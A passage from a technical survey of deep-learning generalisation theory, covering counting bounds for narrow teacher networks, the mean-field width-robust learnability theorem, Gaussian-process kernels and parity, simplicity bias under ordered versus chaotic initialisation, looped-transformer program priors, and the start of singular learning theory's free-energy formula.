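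Buzaglo and colleagues calculate how narrow a teacher would have to be for their bound to match the test error of standard networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. To match ResNet50's error of 25%, the teacher would have a twentieth of ResNet50's channels in each layer and about 159,000 weights. To match ResNet18's error of 30%, it would have an eighth of ResNet18's channels in each layer and about 241,000 weights. Neither teacher is absurdly small, but no one can check whether such teachers exist, because gradient descent has much more trouble finding good weights in narrow networks than in wide ones.

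Narrowness also limits which functions the teacher can compute. The teacher in the example depends on its 10 inputs only through 3 weighted sums, so its output stays constant along at least 7 of the 10 independent directions in input space. This is less of a problem for images, because a colour image has only three input channels and the teacher's first layer can easily be wider than that.

### From narrow networks to small circuits

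A circuit can be translated into a teacher with three weight values. If each unit outputs 1 when its sum is positive and 0 otherwise, it can compute AND with the sum a + b − 1, OR with a + b, and NOT a with 1 − a. A unit can also copy a single bit to the next layer, so a chain of units can replace a wire that skips layers. Any function with a small circuit of depth L therefore has a narrow teacher of about the same depth, and the theorem gives a lower bound on the function's probability under random three-valued weights.

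The XOR of 1,000 bits shows how good this bound is. Two units can compute a XOR b, one with the sum a − b and the other with the sum b − a. At most one of them outputs 1, and their outputs add up to the XOR. Ten layers of these pairs, starting with 500 pairs, compute the XOR of 1,000 bits as a tree. Every weight is −1, 0 or 1. The largest layer has 1,000 units, and the whole network has about 1.67 million weights.

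The total is therefore about 2.6 million bits. For an error of 1%, the lemma requires about 183 million examples, a negligible fraction of the 2^1000 possible inputs. The network works just as well when the label is the parity of a hidden subset, since the first layer can ignore the other bits. If units have scaling factors, making the student ten times as wide adds about 2% to the total.

So a random network that fits the data will almost certainly have learned the hidden parity. But counting circuits gave 26,000 bits and 1.8 million examples for the same target, about a hundred times fewer. Only about 6,000 of the 1.67 million weights in the XOR network are nonzero. The rest are connections that the circuit doesn't have, and a uniform prior still uses 1.58 bits for each one. A circuit description lists only the wires that exist, so missing wires add no bits.

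A different weight prior would remove most of the gap. Suppose each weight is zero with probability 99.64%, the fraction of zeros in the XOR network, and otherwise −1 or 1 with equal chance. The number of bits needed to specify the network then drops to about 63,000, within a factor of three of the circuit count. Uniform random weights do favour small circuits, but much less strongly than a prior that sets most weights to zero.

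### Real-valued weights, wrong labels and attention

The number of bits needed to silence a unit depends on the precision of the weights. With 32-bit weights, silencing one unit in the first example takes 32 bits instead of 1.58. With real-valued weights, a weight is exactly zero with probability zero, so the number of bits is infinite.

Buzaglo and colleagues prove a separate theorem for real-valued weights. It covers only networks with one hidden layer and one family of activation functions, and it requires the student to copy the teacher only approximately. Each hidden unit of the teacher splits the input space with a flat boundary, and the theorem assumes that no training input lies within some angle of any boundary. A student unit's boundary can then be off by up to that angle and still put every training input on the same side as the teacher's. A second margin, at the output, allows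 surplus student units to make small nonzero contributions. If the margins are wide, the real-valued bound is better than the one for discrete weights. For inputs drawn from a normal distribution, though, the measured margins were close to the precision of the computer's arithmetic, so the real-valued bound was no improvement. Bushnaq's *From SLT to AIT* also derives an error bound from a uniform prior over real-valued weights.

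The guarantee is weaker when some training labels are wrong, because a network that fits them must compute the teacher's function and also reproduce the mistakes. If 5% of N labels are wrong, specifying which ones takes about 0.29·N bits. This number grows in proportion to the data, so the lemma's error bound no longer shrinks to zero. Repeating the counting argument with these extra bits gives a limit of 1 − 2^(−0.29), or about 18% disagreement with fresh labels from the same noisy source. The best possible figure is 5%, and guessing gives 50%.

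The estimate assumes that a network can store the mistakes in about as much space as it takes to list them, which is far from obvious. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) justifies this assumption for networks with two-valued weights, using a new bound on the size of circuits that only have to be right on some of their inputs. It proves that the smallest network that fits noisy data and a random network that fits it both have errors in this middle range, worse than the best possible but much better than guessing. If the learner may leave some training errors, the lemma of Buzaglo and colleagues extends more easily, but the number of examples needed then grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

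For transformers, the architecture behind current language models, there is so far only a remark by Buzaglo and colleagues that a similar count may work for attention layers if the student has redundant attention heads and the network omits layer normalisation. Practically all transformers use layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using all of them together, so a surplus unit can influence the others even when no other unit uses its output directly.

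### Networks of unlimited width

Silencing each surplus unit takes extra bits, so the guarantee gets worse as the student gets wider. With a million hidden units, the three-unit teacher takes about 1.6 million bits. The result that Hänni and Vaintrob announced in *A circuit prior in NN-bayes* has no such limit, since it covers "even arbitrarily overparametrized" networks. In a spring 2026 comment on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, Hänni thought that the two of them could "probably" prove such a theorem, at least for weights meeting a "robustness condition" that he was not sure was natural. In June, *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) proved the full theorem without that condition.

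Their prior draws weights from bell curves, and everything depends on how the output is scaled. The network's output is the average over its N last-layer neurons,

f(x) = (1/N) · (α_1·φ_1(x) + … + α_N·φ_N(x)),

where φ_i(x) is the output of neuron i, between −1 and 1, and α_i is a weight of typical size 1. The more common choice in theory is to divide by √N. Random terms partly cancel, so their sum has a typical size of √N, and dividing by √N leaves an output of about 1. Dividing by N leaves almost nothing. At a width of 10,000, the output of a random network is typically 0.01 or less.

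To produce an output near 1 under this scaling, which physicists call mean-field, the neurons can't rely on chance. Most of them have to lean in a helpful direction, and each one that does so costs some prior probability. The total cost is therefore proportional to N, and the useful quantity is the cost per neuron,

s = −(1/N) · ln Prob(mean squared error ≤ ε), as N goes to infinity.

Vaintrob and Hänni call s the reduced entropy. It measures how complicated a target is for this prior, independently of the width. But ln(1/P) is now about N·s, so the lemma of Buzaglo and colleagues would require infinitely many examples at infinite width. The proof needs another way to bound the number of examples.

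The theorem considers targets on d bits as d grows, with the number of layers fixed and all inputs equally likely. It proves that four conditions are equivalent:

- a Bayesian network of infinite width learns the target from a number of examples polynomial in d;
- a Bayesian network of polynomial width does so too;
- some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the target with an error that vanishes as d grows;
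- s is polynomial in d.

A quantity is polynomial in d if it grows no faster than some fixed power of d, such as d³, whereas 2^d outgrows every fixed power. The third condition concerns only whether a small network for the target exists. If one does, the Bayesian learner finds the target from a moderate amount of data, however wide its own network is; otherwise, no moderate amount is enough.

### Why the width drops out

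Vaintrob and Hänni use all of the student's neurons, including the surplus ones that have no effect in Buzaglo and colleagues' construction. If the teacher has 3 neurons per layer and the student has 3,000, the student's neurons form three groups of 1,000, and each group copies a different teacher neuron. Each copy receives the same input and produces the same output as its original, so the average over the 3,000 copies equals the average over the 3 originals.

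This construction fixes only a few numbers per neuron. A neuron in a middle layer may have 3,000 incoming weights from three groups of neurons, but if all neurons in a group have the same output, only the sum of the weights from each group matters. That leaves three numbers to fix. Individual weights can vary randomly around their group's mean, because deviations that add up to zero have no effect. Counting the first layer and the output as well, the construction fixes d + W + 1 numbers per neuron, where d is the number of inputs and W is the teacher's width. With 10 inputs and W = 3, that makes 14 numbers, however wide the student is. Random weights have probability zero of hitting exact real values, so the actual construction fixes these numbers only to within a small tolerance, and the proof shows that the resulting errors stay small.

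The prior probability of matching a small teacher therefore has a small negative logarithm per neuron, K. Vaintrob and Hänni's learner weights each network by its prior probability times exp(−N·b·T), where N is the width, T is the network's mean squared error on the training set and b is a constant. If the prior gives probability e^(−N·K) to networks with a training error of at most ε, the average training error of the learner's networks is at most ε + K/b, which doesn't depend on N. With K = 50 and b = 1,000, for example, the average exceeds ε by at most 0.05.

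The cancellation works because the learner treats its data as more reliable as the network gets wider. An ordinary Bayesian learner with a fixed noise level would not do this. The assumption is mild for labels without errors, since conditioning on them exactly amounts to treating them as perfectly reliable, but it would need a separate justification for noisy labels.

Low training error doesn't guarantee low test error, because a network of infinite width can memorise anything. The main part of the proof shows that small networks can closely approximate the ones this learner produces. The approximation averages over only N0 of the neurons, chosen at random. If each neuron contributes between −1 and 1, about 560,000 neurons are enough to reproduce the average of an infinite number to within 0.05 on all 2^1000 possible inputs at once. The chance of a large deviation on one input falls exponentially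 with N0, so N0 only has to grow in proportion to d to cover all 2^d inputs.

That calculation covers one layer. In deeper networks, errors in one layer pass into the next, and training could in principle spread what it has learned thinly over very many directions, where a sample of neurons would miss it. Vaintrob and Hänni separate the strong directions in each layer from the weak ones. The strengths add up to at most 1, so at most 1,000 directions can have a strength of 0.001 or more. In those directions, the sampled neurons reproduce what the network has learned. In the weaker ones, Vaintrob and Hänni replace what the neurons learned with fresh random noise from the prior, and prove that this hardly changes the output on any input.

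Every network the learner is likely to return therefore agrees closely with some network of polynomial size. The classical argument applies to networks of that size, so with polynomially many examples, all of them have training error close to their test error.

In the other direction, suppose the learner succeeds with n examples. A network with about n neurons can memorise any n labels, so by the copying construction, the negative log-probability per neuron of fitting the training set under the prior is at most polynomial in n. The learner's networks fit the training set and also predict well on new inputs, so accurate networks can't be much less probable under the prior than networks that fit the training set. Sampling neurons from an accurate network gives a small network for the target.

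Vaintrob's post *generalization and infinite width* describes the same structure informally, in terms of neurons having jobs. There may be infinitely many neurons, but there are only finitely many jobs, and each neuron's connections depend only on its job. When such a network learns a Boolean circuit, the jobs can correspond to the gates, so that a neuron for one gate reads from the neurons for the two gates that feed it. Vaintrob reports seeing roughly this structure in networks that learn XOR.

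### The 1,000-bit XOR and the price of depth

Vaintrob mentioned a depth-2 construction by Hänni in the discussion of the 1,000-bit XOR under *A circuit prior in NN-bayes*. A standard way to compute parity with one hidden layer is to count how many of the relevant bits are 1. Neuron j outputs 1 if at least j of the relevant bits are 1, for j from 1 to 1,000, and the output layer combines these values with alternating signs, as h1 − h2 + h3 − … If exactly five bits are 1, the first five neurons output 1 and the result is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. If six are, the result is 0. The width equals the number of bits and the weights have polynomial size, so the theorem applies to the parity of any hidden subset.

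The shallow construction matters because the power of d in the theorem's bounds grows with the number of layers L. Even with an optimistic bound of d^L, 1,000 bits would give a million examples for two layers and 10^30 for ten. The theorem is therefore useless in practice for the ten-layer XOR tree, although Buzaglo and colleagues' count gives 183 million examples for the same tree. Vaintrob writes that the bounds may be practical for two or three layers but are "horrible" for deep networks.

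The other assumptions look less serious. Activation functions must be bounded, which excludes the usual ReLU but allows a ReLU capped at a high value. Inputs must be uniform random bits, though Vaintrob thinks other bounded inputs would work too. The theorem covers polynomial and infinite widths, but not the very large finite widths between them. Extending the proof to those widths would need a stronger result about how closely a layer's average follows its infinite-width limit, and Vaintrob writes that he and Hänni don't yet know how to prove it for this scaling. They plan a companion paper on priors that favour small weights even more strongly, where the argument is easier and also covers those widths.

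### What would complete the bridge to circuits

Hänni wanted an explanation of generalisation that fails for priors that generalise badly, since otherwise it would wrongly imply that they generalise well. The mean-field theorem meets this requirement, because its proof doesn't apply when the network's output is divided by √N instead of N. That scaling turns an infinitely wide network into a fixed kernel method, which needs more than polynomially many examples to learn parities.

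But ordinary initialisation is closer to the √N choice, and no theorem of this kind covers it at realistic widths. Uniform discrete weights and mean-field bell curves are convenient for proofs, but engineers normally use neither. Dmitry Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan argue in *Mean field sequence* that it makes no sense to ask which infinite-width limit a real network is in, because no real network is wide enough. Some of what it learns may look like one limit and some like the other. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues change the prior over functions considerably just by moving the initial weights between two regimes, so a theorem would have to state the size of the weights as well as the width. A lower bound on P for functions with small circuits, proved for bell-curve weights of the usual size and a width of a few thousand, would settle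 the matter. A family of small circuits with provably tiny P under the same conditions would refute such a bound.

The dependence on depth may come from the proof rather than from the networks themselves. Vaintrob and Hänni expect to remove it by restricting the prior to networks in which small disturbances don't grow from layer to layer. This restriction resembles the robustness condition in Hänni's earlier comment, and his doubt about whether that condition is natural would apply here too. The XOR tree is a good test because its depth grows with the logarithm of the number of bits. It would be progress to prove that the tree's cost per neuron is polynomial, with a power that doesn't grow with depth, or to find a family of deep circuits that stay small but whose cost per neuron grows faster than any polynomial.

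Neither theorem shows that a network's prior matches an explicit circuit prior. The count by Buzaglo and colleagues, like the earlier bound for gate lists, proves only one direction of an equivalence. Vaintrob and Hänni have both directions, but only up to polynomial factors, which are too loose to distinguish 26,000 bits from 2.6 million. They decline to state their result as a theorem about circuits because their conversions change the depth and raise sizes to a power that depends on the depth. The field still lacks a precise rule that assigns each circuit a complexity, for instance by its number of wires, along with a proof that −ln P(f), or its value per neuron for very wide networks, stays within a constant factor of the lowest complexity of any circuit for f. The XOR calculation suggests that such a rule would have to count missing wires if the weight prior is uniform, and that a prior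 with mostly zero weights would come closer to the usual measure of circuit size.

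## Weight priors that do not favour small circuits

Vaintrob and Hänni's guarantee doesn't cover the more common scaling, which divides the output by √N. With that scaling, the prior of an infinitely wide network has an exact formula, and it doesn't favour small circuits.

### Infinitely wide networks as Gaussian processes

Take a network with one hidden layer of N units, draw every weight independently from a bell curve, and let the output be

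f(x) = (1/√N) · (α_1·φ_1(x) + … + α_N·φ_N(x)).

For a fixed input x, this is a sum of N independent random terms, so by the central limit theorem its distribution approaches a bell curve as N grows. The same holds jointly for the outputs on any finite list of inputs. A random function with this property is called a Gaussian process. If its mean is zero, as here, a single function called the kernel describes it completely:

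K(x, y) = the average of φ(x)·φ(y) over random hidden units.

When the kernel K(x, y) is large, random networks tend to give x and y similar outputs. The same argument applies to deeper networks, one layer at a time. Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, use the kernel to work out which functions of bits a random network tends to compute.

The calculation is easier if we write bit 0 as +1 and bit 1 as −1. XOR then becomes multiplication, and the parity of a set S of bits is the product of those bits, χ_S(x). Bell-curve weights have no preferred direction in input space, so K depends only on the lengths of x and y and the angle between them. All vectors of d such bits have the same length, and the angle between two of them depends only on the number of positions where they differ, so K depends only on that number.

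Now write y as x with some bits flipped, so that y_i = x_i·z_i, where z_i = −1 marks a flip. The kernel depends only on z, and χ_S(y) = χ_S(x)·χ_S(z). Averaging K(x, y)·χ_S(y) over all y therefore gives back χ_S(x), multiplied by a number μ that depends only on how many bits S contains. In the language of linear algebra, each parity is an eigenfunction of the kernel with eigenvalue μ, and since the 2^d parities form a complete set, they diagonalise it. A random network is then a random mixture of parities,

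f(x) = the sum over all S of √μ_|S| · ω_S · χ_S(x),

where the ω_S are independent draws from a standard bell curve. The number of bits in S is called the degree.

The three-bit network from the first section shows what the mixture looks like. Give it infinitely many hidden units, no output bias, and hidden biases that contribute as much variance as the three inputs together. The kernel then has these eigenvalues, as shares of the total variance:

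| Parity | How many | Share of each |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 62.5% |
| One bit | 3 | 11.3% |
| Two bits | 3 | 1.1% |
| Three bits | 1 | 0.17% |

The target x1 XOR x2 takes a single XOR gate but gets about a hundredth of the variance.

### Why high-degree parities need so many examples

With a Gaussian process prior, the average Bayesian prediction is a weighted sum of the kernel's values between the new input and the training inputs. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021) prove a conservation law for this kind of prediction in *The Eigenlearning Framework*. They define the learnability of a target as the average of target times prediction over all inputs. For a parity, it is 0 if the learner has learned nothing and 1 if it has learned the parity perfectly. When the learner fits its n examples exactly, the learnabilities of all 2^d parities add up to exactly n for any kernel, so changing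 the kernel only changes how that total is divided among the parities.

Parities of the same degree get equal shares of the total learnability on average. There are 166 million three-bit parities on 1,000 bits, so with n training examples, each has a learnability of at most n divided by 166 million. The mean squared error is at least (1 − learnability)². Always predicting zero gives an error of 1, and reducing it to 0.25 takes at least 83 million examples. A learner that could test every three-bit parity would need about 40 examples.

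This argument says nothing about the parity of all d bits, because there is only one. For that case the proof uses a theorem of Yang and Salman, who show that the eigenvalues never increase along the even degrees or along the odd ones. If d is odd, the full parity therefore has the smallest share among the 2^(d−1) parities of odd degree, and its learnability is at most n/2^(d−1). For 31 bits, an error of 0.25 takes at least 537 million examples, a quarter of all possible inputs. The same parity has a circuit of 30 XOR gates. By the counting argument for circuits, a learner that picked any 30-gate circuit consistent with its data would be 99% accurate after about 33,000 examples. (The kernel bound concerns squared error. A faint prediction with the right sign would still classify correctly, and the bound alone doesn't exclude that.)

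Under this prior, simple functions are those of low degree. On 1,000 bits there are 499,500 two-bit parities, and a random mixture of all of them is exactly as learnable as x1 XOR x2 alone, even though it takes about half a million numbers to write down. Only functions of very low degree can be learned in practice. Yang and Salman calculate that with 576 inputs, about the number of pixels in a small image, the functions of degree up to five span some 520 billion dimensions, compared with about 15 million images in ImageNet.

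### The tangent kernel and feature learning

The Gaussian process describes Bayesian learning, and also gradient descent that trains only the last layer. Gradient descent on all the layers has a matching limit. With the right scaling, each weight in a very wide network barely moves during training, so the output is close to its linear approximation around the initial weights θ0:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ0) + ∇f(x; θ0) · (θ − θ0).

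The gradient ∇f(x; θ0) is a fixed list of features of x, and training only reweights them. Their kernel, ∇f(x; θ0)·∇f(y; θ0), is the neural tangent kernel. In a fully connected network, it too depends only on the lengths of x and y and the angle between them. The parities are again its eigenfunctions, and the eigenvalue ordering and the lower bound for the full parity still hold.

Yang and Salman find that the tangent kernel usually gives complicated parities a larger share than the Gaussian process kernel does, and that extra layers help with higher degrees up to some optimal depth. Neither the tangent kernel nor extra layers can reverse the ordering. The fault also appears at finite width. When Simon, Dickens and colleagues trained wide finite networks on ten functions defined on a circle, the learnabilities still added up to roughly the number of examples. In one of their experiments,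 the theory's predictions held up well even at a width of 20.

Both limits fix the features without using the labels, and the conservation law relies on this. Feature learning removes the restriction. Suppose training strengthens the weights on three relevant bits out of 1,000 and shrinks the rest. The kernel then no longer treats all bits alike, and the target competes with the seven other parities of those three bits instead of with 166 million. Under the mean-field scaling, the network can't fit its labels unless its neurons change, so the lower bound doesn't apply. But gradient descent still has to find the relevant bits.

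### Ordered and chaotic weights

Larger initial weights can also remove a network's preference for simple functions, even if its architecture and width stay the same. The effect depends on the activation function. Take tanh, which flattens out at −1 and 1. When the weights are small, the network is in what physicists call the ordered regime, where its units respond weakly to changes in their inputs and two similar inputs become more alike from layer to layer. When the weights are large, it is in the chaotic regime, where most units sit near −1 or 1 and a small change can push a unit from one extreme to the other, so differences between inputs grow from layer to layer.

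The Gaussian process formulas give an extreme example. Yang and Salman study the activation erf, a close relative of tanh. Suppose the network has no biases and σw² = 4, where σw² is the variance of a unit's weighted sum when its inputs have typical size 1. Two seven-bit inputs that differ in one bit start with a correlation of 5/7, or about 0.71. The correlation falls to about 0.2 after ten layers and below 0.01 after 32, so the network's outputs on neighbouring inputs are almost independent. Yang and Salman find that all the nonzero eigenvalues of the 32-layer network's kernel are equal. If the output is then rounded to one bit, the prior is uniform over the 2^64 functions whose output reverses when every input bit is flipped. A Bayesian learner with this prior would learn from each example only the label of the input with every bit flipped.

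Mingard and colleagues used this transition to control how strongly random networks favour simple functions. Earlier work had found this preference, but nobody could easily weaken it to see whether generalisation suffered. The preference changes with the size of the weights in tanh networks, but barely changes in networks of ReLU units (the rule from the three-bit network), because larger weights there mostly scale up the output.

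Mingard and colleagues' main networks had seven input bits, ten layers and 40 units per layer. They drew the weights from a bell curve whose width σw ranged from 1 to 8. A function of seven bits is a list of 128 one-bit answers, so there are 2^128 such functions, about 3 × 10^38. To measure a function's complexity K, they wrote its answers as a string and applied a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which roughly counts the new patterns that appear as one reads along the string. This measure stands in for Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute. They drew 100 million random networks at each setting and recorded how often each function appeared.

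At σw = 1, each extra bit of complexity roughly halves a function's probability but doubles the number of functions, so a random network is about as likely to have low complexity as high. At σw = 8, nearly all random networks compute complex functions, even though the simplest functions are still around 10^25 times as probable as the average function. The average probability is only 3 × 10^−39, so any one of the simplest functions would turn up about once in 30 trillion draws.

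The balance is sensitive to small changes in the prior. If P(f) is proportional to 2^(−a·K(f)), the total probability of all functions with complexity K is proportional to 2^((1−a)·K). When a = 1, this total is the same at every complexity, but when a = 0.9, the most complex functions, at about 128 bits, get about 7,000 times as much total probability as the simplest. Mingard (2025) argues in his doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, that efficient learning needs a prior close to the balanced case, in which a function's probability is inversely proportional to its rank in the list of most probable functions. A prior that falls off more slowly leaves a lasting error, and one that falls off faster underfits many targets.

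The effect on trained networks was large. Mingard and colleagues trained on 64 of the 128 inputs until the network made no training errors, then tested on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set. On simple targets, networks that started at σw = 1 had much lower test errors than those that started at σw = 8. The σw = 1 networks usually learned functions simpler than the target, while the σw = 8 networks usually learned more complex ones. Both did badly on very complex targets. In another test, with 100 training inputs, the researchers found no fitting function with complexity above about 70 in 10,000 samples from the σw = 1 network, and none below about 70 in 10,000 samples from the σw = 8 network.

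Image data gave similar results. Networks with 200 units per layer, trained on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST or 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, made more test errors as σw or the number of layers increased. Corrupting a quarter or half of the digit labels, which makes the target more complex, reduced these differences. These datasets are far too large to count functions, so the link to the prior is an analogy with the seven-bit case, supported by a rougher complexity measure. The Boolean experiment is stronger evidence because it changes the prior while holding the architecture and data fixed, and generalisation gets worse, as the theory predicts. Whether training follows the prior closely or only starts from it is a separate question.

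### Simple strings and small circuits

Even the σw = 1 result falls short of a circuit prior, as the parity of all seven bits shows. This function is simple both because its circuit has six XOR gates and because its string of 128 answers compresses well. Each time the string doubles in length, the new half consists of two blocks that have already appeared. But in the kernel description the function has the highest possible degree, and no other parity of odd degree has a smaller share of the prior.

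The two results are consistent because the formula that Mingard and colleagues fit, P(f) ≲ 2^(−a·K(f)+b), is only an upper bound on a function's probability. Complex functions can't be probable, but a particular simple function may still be rare. A circuit prior needs a lower bound on the probability of every function with a small circuit. Buzaglo and colleagues prove one for their discrete weights, but the experiments on seven bits don't establish one for ordinary weights.

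Mingard's thesis identifies a different notion of simplicity in one solvable case, a discrete network whose settings correspond one to one with formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF). A DNF formula is an OR of several ANDs, such as (x1 AND NOT x2) OR (x2 AND x3). The thesis proves that the prior exponentially favours functions with short DNFs. Seven-bit parity has about the longest DNF possible. Flipping any bit changes the answer, so each AND must include all seven bits and can cover only one input. Its DNF therefore has 64 ANDs of seven bits each, although six XOR gates can compute the same function. These networks can't learn functions with long DNFs.

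Sterkenburg applies his objection to universal simplicity to the earlier experiments on random ReLU networks. He argues that they identified one particular preference that matches one particular compression method, and that this "can only be a starting point". Parity illustrates the objection, because its complexity differs greatly depending on whether it is measured by compression of the answer string, circuit size, degree or DNF length. Anyone who claims that networks prefer simple functions therefore has to specify which measure they mean.

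### Random networks that can run any program

The networks discussed so far do a fixed amount of computation. A looped network applies the same layers repeatedly and, with unlimited working memory, can imitate any computer. One might expect random weights in such a network to act like random programs, with short programs appearing most often.

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) tests this for a looped transformer. Each weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ, up to some maximum size. The network applies one transformer block repeatedly, and its memory grows by one position each time. At every step, one readout determines whether to emit a symbol and another determines whether to stop. The main theorem links the smallest weights that can compute a function to the length of its shortest program, so it concerns the best network for each function. The prior depends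 instead on what a typical random network computes, and the result there is mostly negative.

Suppose every weight is drawn independently from the same distribution, which may change as the network grows without limit. Let m be the expected number of nonzero weights, and assume that m either converges to a finite value or goes to infinity.

As m goes to infinity, the probability that the total size of the weights stays below any fixed limit goes to zero. This is because every nonzero weight has size at least δ, and the probability of getting fewer than half the expected number of nonzero weights is at most 4/m.

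If m stays finite as the number of weights D grows, almost every network is silent, meaning that it never emits a symbol on any input. To emit, a network needs an internal coordinate with one nonzero weight leading in and another leading out to the readout. There are at most D such pairs of weights for each readout. Each weight is nonzero with probability m/D, so both weights in a pair are nonzero with probability (m/D)². Counting both readouts, the chance that the network ever emits or stops is at most 2m²/D. With 100 nonzero weights on average, this bound is 2% for a network with a million weights and 0.002% for one with a billion.

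Under Solomonoff's prior, by contrast, a program's probability depends only on its length. The second case can't be a program prior because it puts nearly all of its probability on producing no output. Any fixed distribution that gives nonzero values some probability falls under the first case, where the proposition is much less restrictive. It excludes networks whose weights are small in total, but a network with many nonzero weights may still compute a simple function, as the examples of padded programs and surplus units showed. In the version of November 2026, Musat leaves open whether priors of this kind give a sensible distribution over programs, and what happens if the network's dimensions are random too.

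Penalising large weights directly doesn't fix this either. Suppose the prior on a function is proportional to β^(−w), where w is the smallest total weight, in suitable units, that computes the function. A network can store information in which of its weights are nonzero, so the number of functions that need total weight w grows roughly like w^w. This outgrows β^w for every β, so the probabilities add up to infinity.

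*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) constructs a correspondence between transformer weights and Turing machine programs, and uses it to derive training objectives with asymptotic guarantees on compression. A prior designed around such a correspondence can favour short programs because it treats the weights jointly rather than independently. Nobody initialises networks this way, so the result shows what a transformer could support but doesn't describe how random weights behave.

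### Bushnaq's two conjectures

Bushnaq's argument in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?* is conditional on the network being able to roughly approximate a universal computer with limited resources, with weight settings serving as programs. *From SLT to AIT* turns this idea into two conjectures, both comparing a Bayesian learner with a uniform prior over a network's weights to one with a uniform prior over programs on a machine with limited time and memory.

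The first conjecture is that programs can replace networks. For any weight setting, the program learner's total loss should exceed that of the network function with those weights by at most the description length of the weights, in the network's own terms, plus the length of a program that simulates the architecture, provided the machine has enough time and memory for the simulation. Bushnaq guesses that something like this is true.

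A recent theorem supports it for machines without those limits. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, take any Bayesian model that meets certain computability conditions and build a single program that imitates it. The program divides the space of weights into cells, because drawing an exact real-valued weight setting would take infinitely many random bits. It picks a cell at random according to the prior and generates the first piece of data from the cell's centre. As it generates more data, it picks smaller and smaller cells within the first. The cells shrink fast enough that the error in the log probability at step t is at most 1/t². These bounds add up to about 1.64, so the program's probability for any data set stays within a factor of about 5.2 of the model's, however much data there is.

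Solomonoff's mixture contains this program, so the mixture's loss is at most the model's loss plus a constant. The theorem assumes that the model gives every outcome at least some fixed positive probability, which excludes labels without noise. It also puts no limit on the program's running time. Bushnaq's version with limits on time and memory is still unproved.

Conversely, the second conjecture is that, for any program within the machine's limits, the network learner's total loss exceeds the program's by at most the length of the program plus a fixed amount for building the machine inside the network. If both conjectures held, replacing programs with networks would matter little more than replacing one programming language with another.

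Bushnaq thinks the second is probably false for many architectures. His definition of a network covers any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials. A quadratic polynomial in bits written as ±1 has zero correlation with the parity of three bits, whatever its coefficients. A program for that parity is only a few instructions long, but a quadratic model cannot learn it from any amount of data.

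So he restricts the conjecture to architectures that can simulate the machine. Recurrent networks can do this, and so can transformers in chain-of-thought mode, where the model writes out intermediate steps and reads them back. He first thought this would be enough, but then got stuck on the proof for transformers. His construction stores the program in the network's weights, with one ReLU neuron for each bit. A short program leaves many neurons unused. If an unused neuron has a very negative bias, it never fires, and its other weights can take almost any value.

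A program's padding bits can take any value, but a spare neuron's bias has to stay negative, and its incoming weights have to stay too small to overcome the bias. These restrictions lower the program's probability under the prior, and Bushnaq keeps getting a factor greater than 1 in front of the program's length. If the factor were 3, a 1,000-bit program could add as much as 3,000 bits of loss instead of 1,000. A constant factor like that would be tolerable, no worse than the effect of changing the gates in a circuit, but the conjecture allows only an added constant.

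In the comments, a reader asks whether a program that filled every weight would solve the problem. Bushnaq agrees that it would if every bit of every weight outside the simulated machine stored one bit of program, but thinks this may be even harder to arrange. Storage can be wasteful as long as whatever is left over is free to vary. He hasn't tried the proof for recurrent networks. The proof may need only a cleverer construction, or being able to simulate a computer may not be enough, in which case the architecture needs some further property that nobody has identified.

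### Which architectures and scalings give a circuit or program prior?

For looped networks with independent weights, the case to study is Musat's first, where the number of nonzero weights grows without limit. One could establish a program prior here by proving a lower bound on the probability of each program's function that depends on the program's length but not on the network's width. One could rule it out by proving that, as the width grows, the probability of every function other than a few trivial ones goes to zero. Bushnaq's second conjecture would hold for a given architecture if programs could be stored in a way that leaves the spare weights completely free. To refute it, someone would have to find an architecture that can simulate the machine but makes some family of short programs far less probable than their length allows.

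For networks without loops, the √N scaling has not been analysed at finite width. The open question is how many examples a Bayesian learner needs in this case to learn the parity of d bits, as a function of d, N and the size of the initial weights. A formula for that number would show the width at which a preference for low degree replaces the preference for small circuits.

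## Volume in weight space as a measure of complexity

A random real-valued weight is never exactly zero, so once weights are real numbers, Buzaglo and colleagues' count puts an infinite price on silencing a unit. The price becomes finite if near misses count too. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, starts from this idea. Its central object is a volume V(ε), the prior probability that random weights have a loss within ε of the best the model can achieve. The loss here is the expected log loss on a fresh example, measured in nats. (A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.)

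Take a model with a single weight w, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, whose loss exceeds the minimum by w². The weights within ε of the best lie between −√ε and √ε, so V(ε) = √ε. If the excess loss is w⁴ instead, V(ε) = ε^(1/4). At ε = 0.0001, these volumes are 1% and 10% of the range, so the flatter loss leaves ten times as much room. In general, the volume shrinks like a power of ε, sometimes with a logarithmic correction:

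V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log(1/ε))^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. In the examples, m = 1, and λ is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) describes λ as the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small. For w², the volume is proportional to √ε, so halving ε divides the volume by √2 and requires half a bit more.

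### The free energy formula

Let L_n(w) be the average log loss of the weights w on n training examples. The free energy is

F_n = −log [average of exp(−n·L_n(w)) over the prior].

The exponential is the probability that the weights w give to the n labels. F_n is therefore the total log loss of a Bayesian learner that predicts the labels one at a time, which is the same quantity that the Solomonoff bound limits. Watanabe's theorem gives its size for large n:

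F_n = n·L_n(w0) + λ·log n − (m−1)·log log n + a bounded remainder.

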